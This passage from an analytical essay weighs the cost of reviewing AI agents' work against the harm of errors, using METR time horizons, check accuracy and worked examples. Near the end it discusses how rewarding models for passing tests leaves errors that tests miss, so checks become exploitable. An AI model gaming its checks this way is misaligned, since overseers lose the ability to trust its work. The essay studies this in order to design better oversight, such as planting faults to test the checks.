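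Wrong refunds hardly affect one another, so r is close to zero. Under the model, it is then best to review everything if the harm h is greater than the cost of review c, and nothing otherwise. On the log-logistic curve, h is $0.73 for a refund that costs $1 to review, and the tenfold loss raises it to about $7.30. If errors spread, as when an agent builds on its own unreviewed code, reviewing only some actions can be best. In one worked example where the harm is a third of the cost of review, people should review about a fifth of the actions. The model leaves out missed errors and flags, so it predicts the direction of the change more reliably than the exact share to review.

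Doubling the horizon wouldn't change any of the decisions. Unchecked upgrades would become cheaper than an engineer on all three curves, but the agent would still fail 8% to 18% of them, and checking is worth its cost when the failure rate is above 3.5%. Halving the horizon to 8 hours wouldn't change any decision either. This is reassuring because METR says its error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, though they are wider for recent models.

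Results from real work could differ by more than that. OpenAI's October success rates for its researchers' tasks imply about 40% success on four-hour tasks. At that rate, an upgrade with a check would cost $404, slightly more than paying an engineer to do it. Research code at an AI company is probably harder than a routine upgrade, but this is another reason to run the 20-upgrade test before trusting the 16-hour figure.

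### When a check lengthens the work an agent can do

A cheap, accurate check lowers the required reliability, so the company can delegate longer tasks. With the same cost formula, and with a person redoing caught errors at the full human price, a check has this effect if:

check cost ÷ (human cost − agent cost) < share caught × (1 − human cost ÷ loss)

The left side is the share of the saving that the check uses up. For the upgrade, the left side is 13% and the right side is 72%. For the refund, they are 42% and 76%. For the report, the left side is larger, at 51% to 46%, so the review shortens the tasks the agent could take on.

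Checking lengthens the usable task most on the flatter curves. For the upgrade, it makes the task about four times longer with constant hazard and ten or eleven times longer on the other curves. Even with a perfect check, the required reliability can't fall below the combined price of agent and check divided by the human price. This minimum is 17.5% for the upgrade, 44% for the refund and 52.5% for the report. A cheaper review would lower the report's minimum, which greater accuracy can't do.

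These gains depend on the check being as accurate as the company assumes. If the upgrade's check caught only 39% of errors, as participants did in the experiment with hidden faults in Python code, the usable lengths would fall to 6.3 hours with constant hazard, 3.4 hours on the Weibull curve and 3.8 hours on the log-logistic curve. Whether to allow the upgrade would then depend on the curve again. The check has to catch about 46% of errors for the upgrade to be allowed on every curve. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that verification must take less effort than uncritical acceptance, because a reviewer who thinks the damage from a missed fault is remote will skim. It also notes that review capacity doesn't grow just because agents produce more code.

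The work must also do no harm before it is checked, which is why the upgrade takes place on a copy of the program. Even when a check saves money, the job may not be worth delegating. If the agent wrote the market report, each dollar spent on review would save $5.75, but the company would still lose heavily by not hiring an analyst. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) similarly separates how much authority a class of tasks receives from how an organisation distributes scarce review effort within that class.

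METR has tried to measure a break-even point directly, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The test was a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where results are fairly easy to check by timing the training. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, but calls this figure very uncertain. The horizons of six models ranged from zero to $3,300, which would pay for 22 hours of human work at METR's assumed rate of $150 an hour. Even with timing as a check, the apparent gains from two older models turned out to be random noise.

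### Are the limits really separate?

One might object that verifiability and reliable task length are almost the same thing. If Wei's verifier's law holds, agents should be most reliable on work that is easy to check, so a company could ignore reliable task length and delegate whatever it can check.

There is good reason to expect some connection. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and maths. *RLPR* (2025) tries to extend such training to other subjects by rewarding a model according to the probability it assigns to a reference answer, but someone still has to supply that answer. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR measures horizons on the kinds of tasks that developers are trying to improve on. Published horizons may therefore make the connection look stronger.

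OpenAI's agents did worse on software than on communication or analysis, although software is usually easier to test. According to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the agents succeeded on 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, compared with 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analysis. The infrastructure tasks may have been longer, or the classifier may have judged them more strictly, so the comparison doesn't refute the objection. But it does show that a company can't infer an agent's success rate from how easy the work is to check.

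Skills learned on checkable tasks can also carry over to open-ended ones. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, only on automatically scored maths problems. Its score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests, rose from 26.5 to 64.2. But answering these requests is much less demanding than writing a 16-hour market report, and the same training could have much less effect on a model that already answers well.

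If agents are worse at work that is hard to check, the case for these decisions is stronger. The calculations use one 16-hour horizon for all three jobs, which would then be too long for the report. The horizon for the upgrade would hardly change, because the upgrade resembles the tasks used to measure it. Future progress may also help the upgrade more than the report. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the index it used to measure Anthropic's recent progress covers easily verified tasks and might overstate the real improvement.

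The company sets the autonomy level based on the other two limits, but also on factors they don't cover. For example, a company that starts holding refunds for a day can allow the agent more freedom, even though neither the agent nor the review has changed.

The agent's training can make the check less accurate, which is more worrying. If developers reward a model for passing tests, the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones that tests miss. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that an automatic check can still be exploitable "because the check isn't the goal". It considers maths answers and software tests relatively safe and search behaviour much riskier. But *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) observes that even for maths and code, rewards based on such checks usually capture only a narrow notion of quality.

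A better agent could therefore make the same check less useful. Suppose the agent's horizon doubles to 32 hours, but the upgrade's check catches only 45% of its errors, down from 90%. The average upgrade would then cost $176–$301 instead of $159–$216, even though the agent would fail less often. Delegation would still be cheaper than the engineer, but more errors would get through. The company can test for this by planting known faults in code the new agent writes and counting how many the check catches. The faults should resemble the new agent's own recent mistakes, because a check that is excellent at finding the previous model's errors may miss the new one's.
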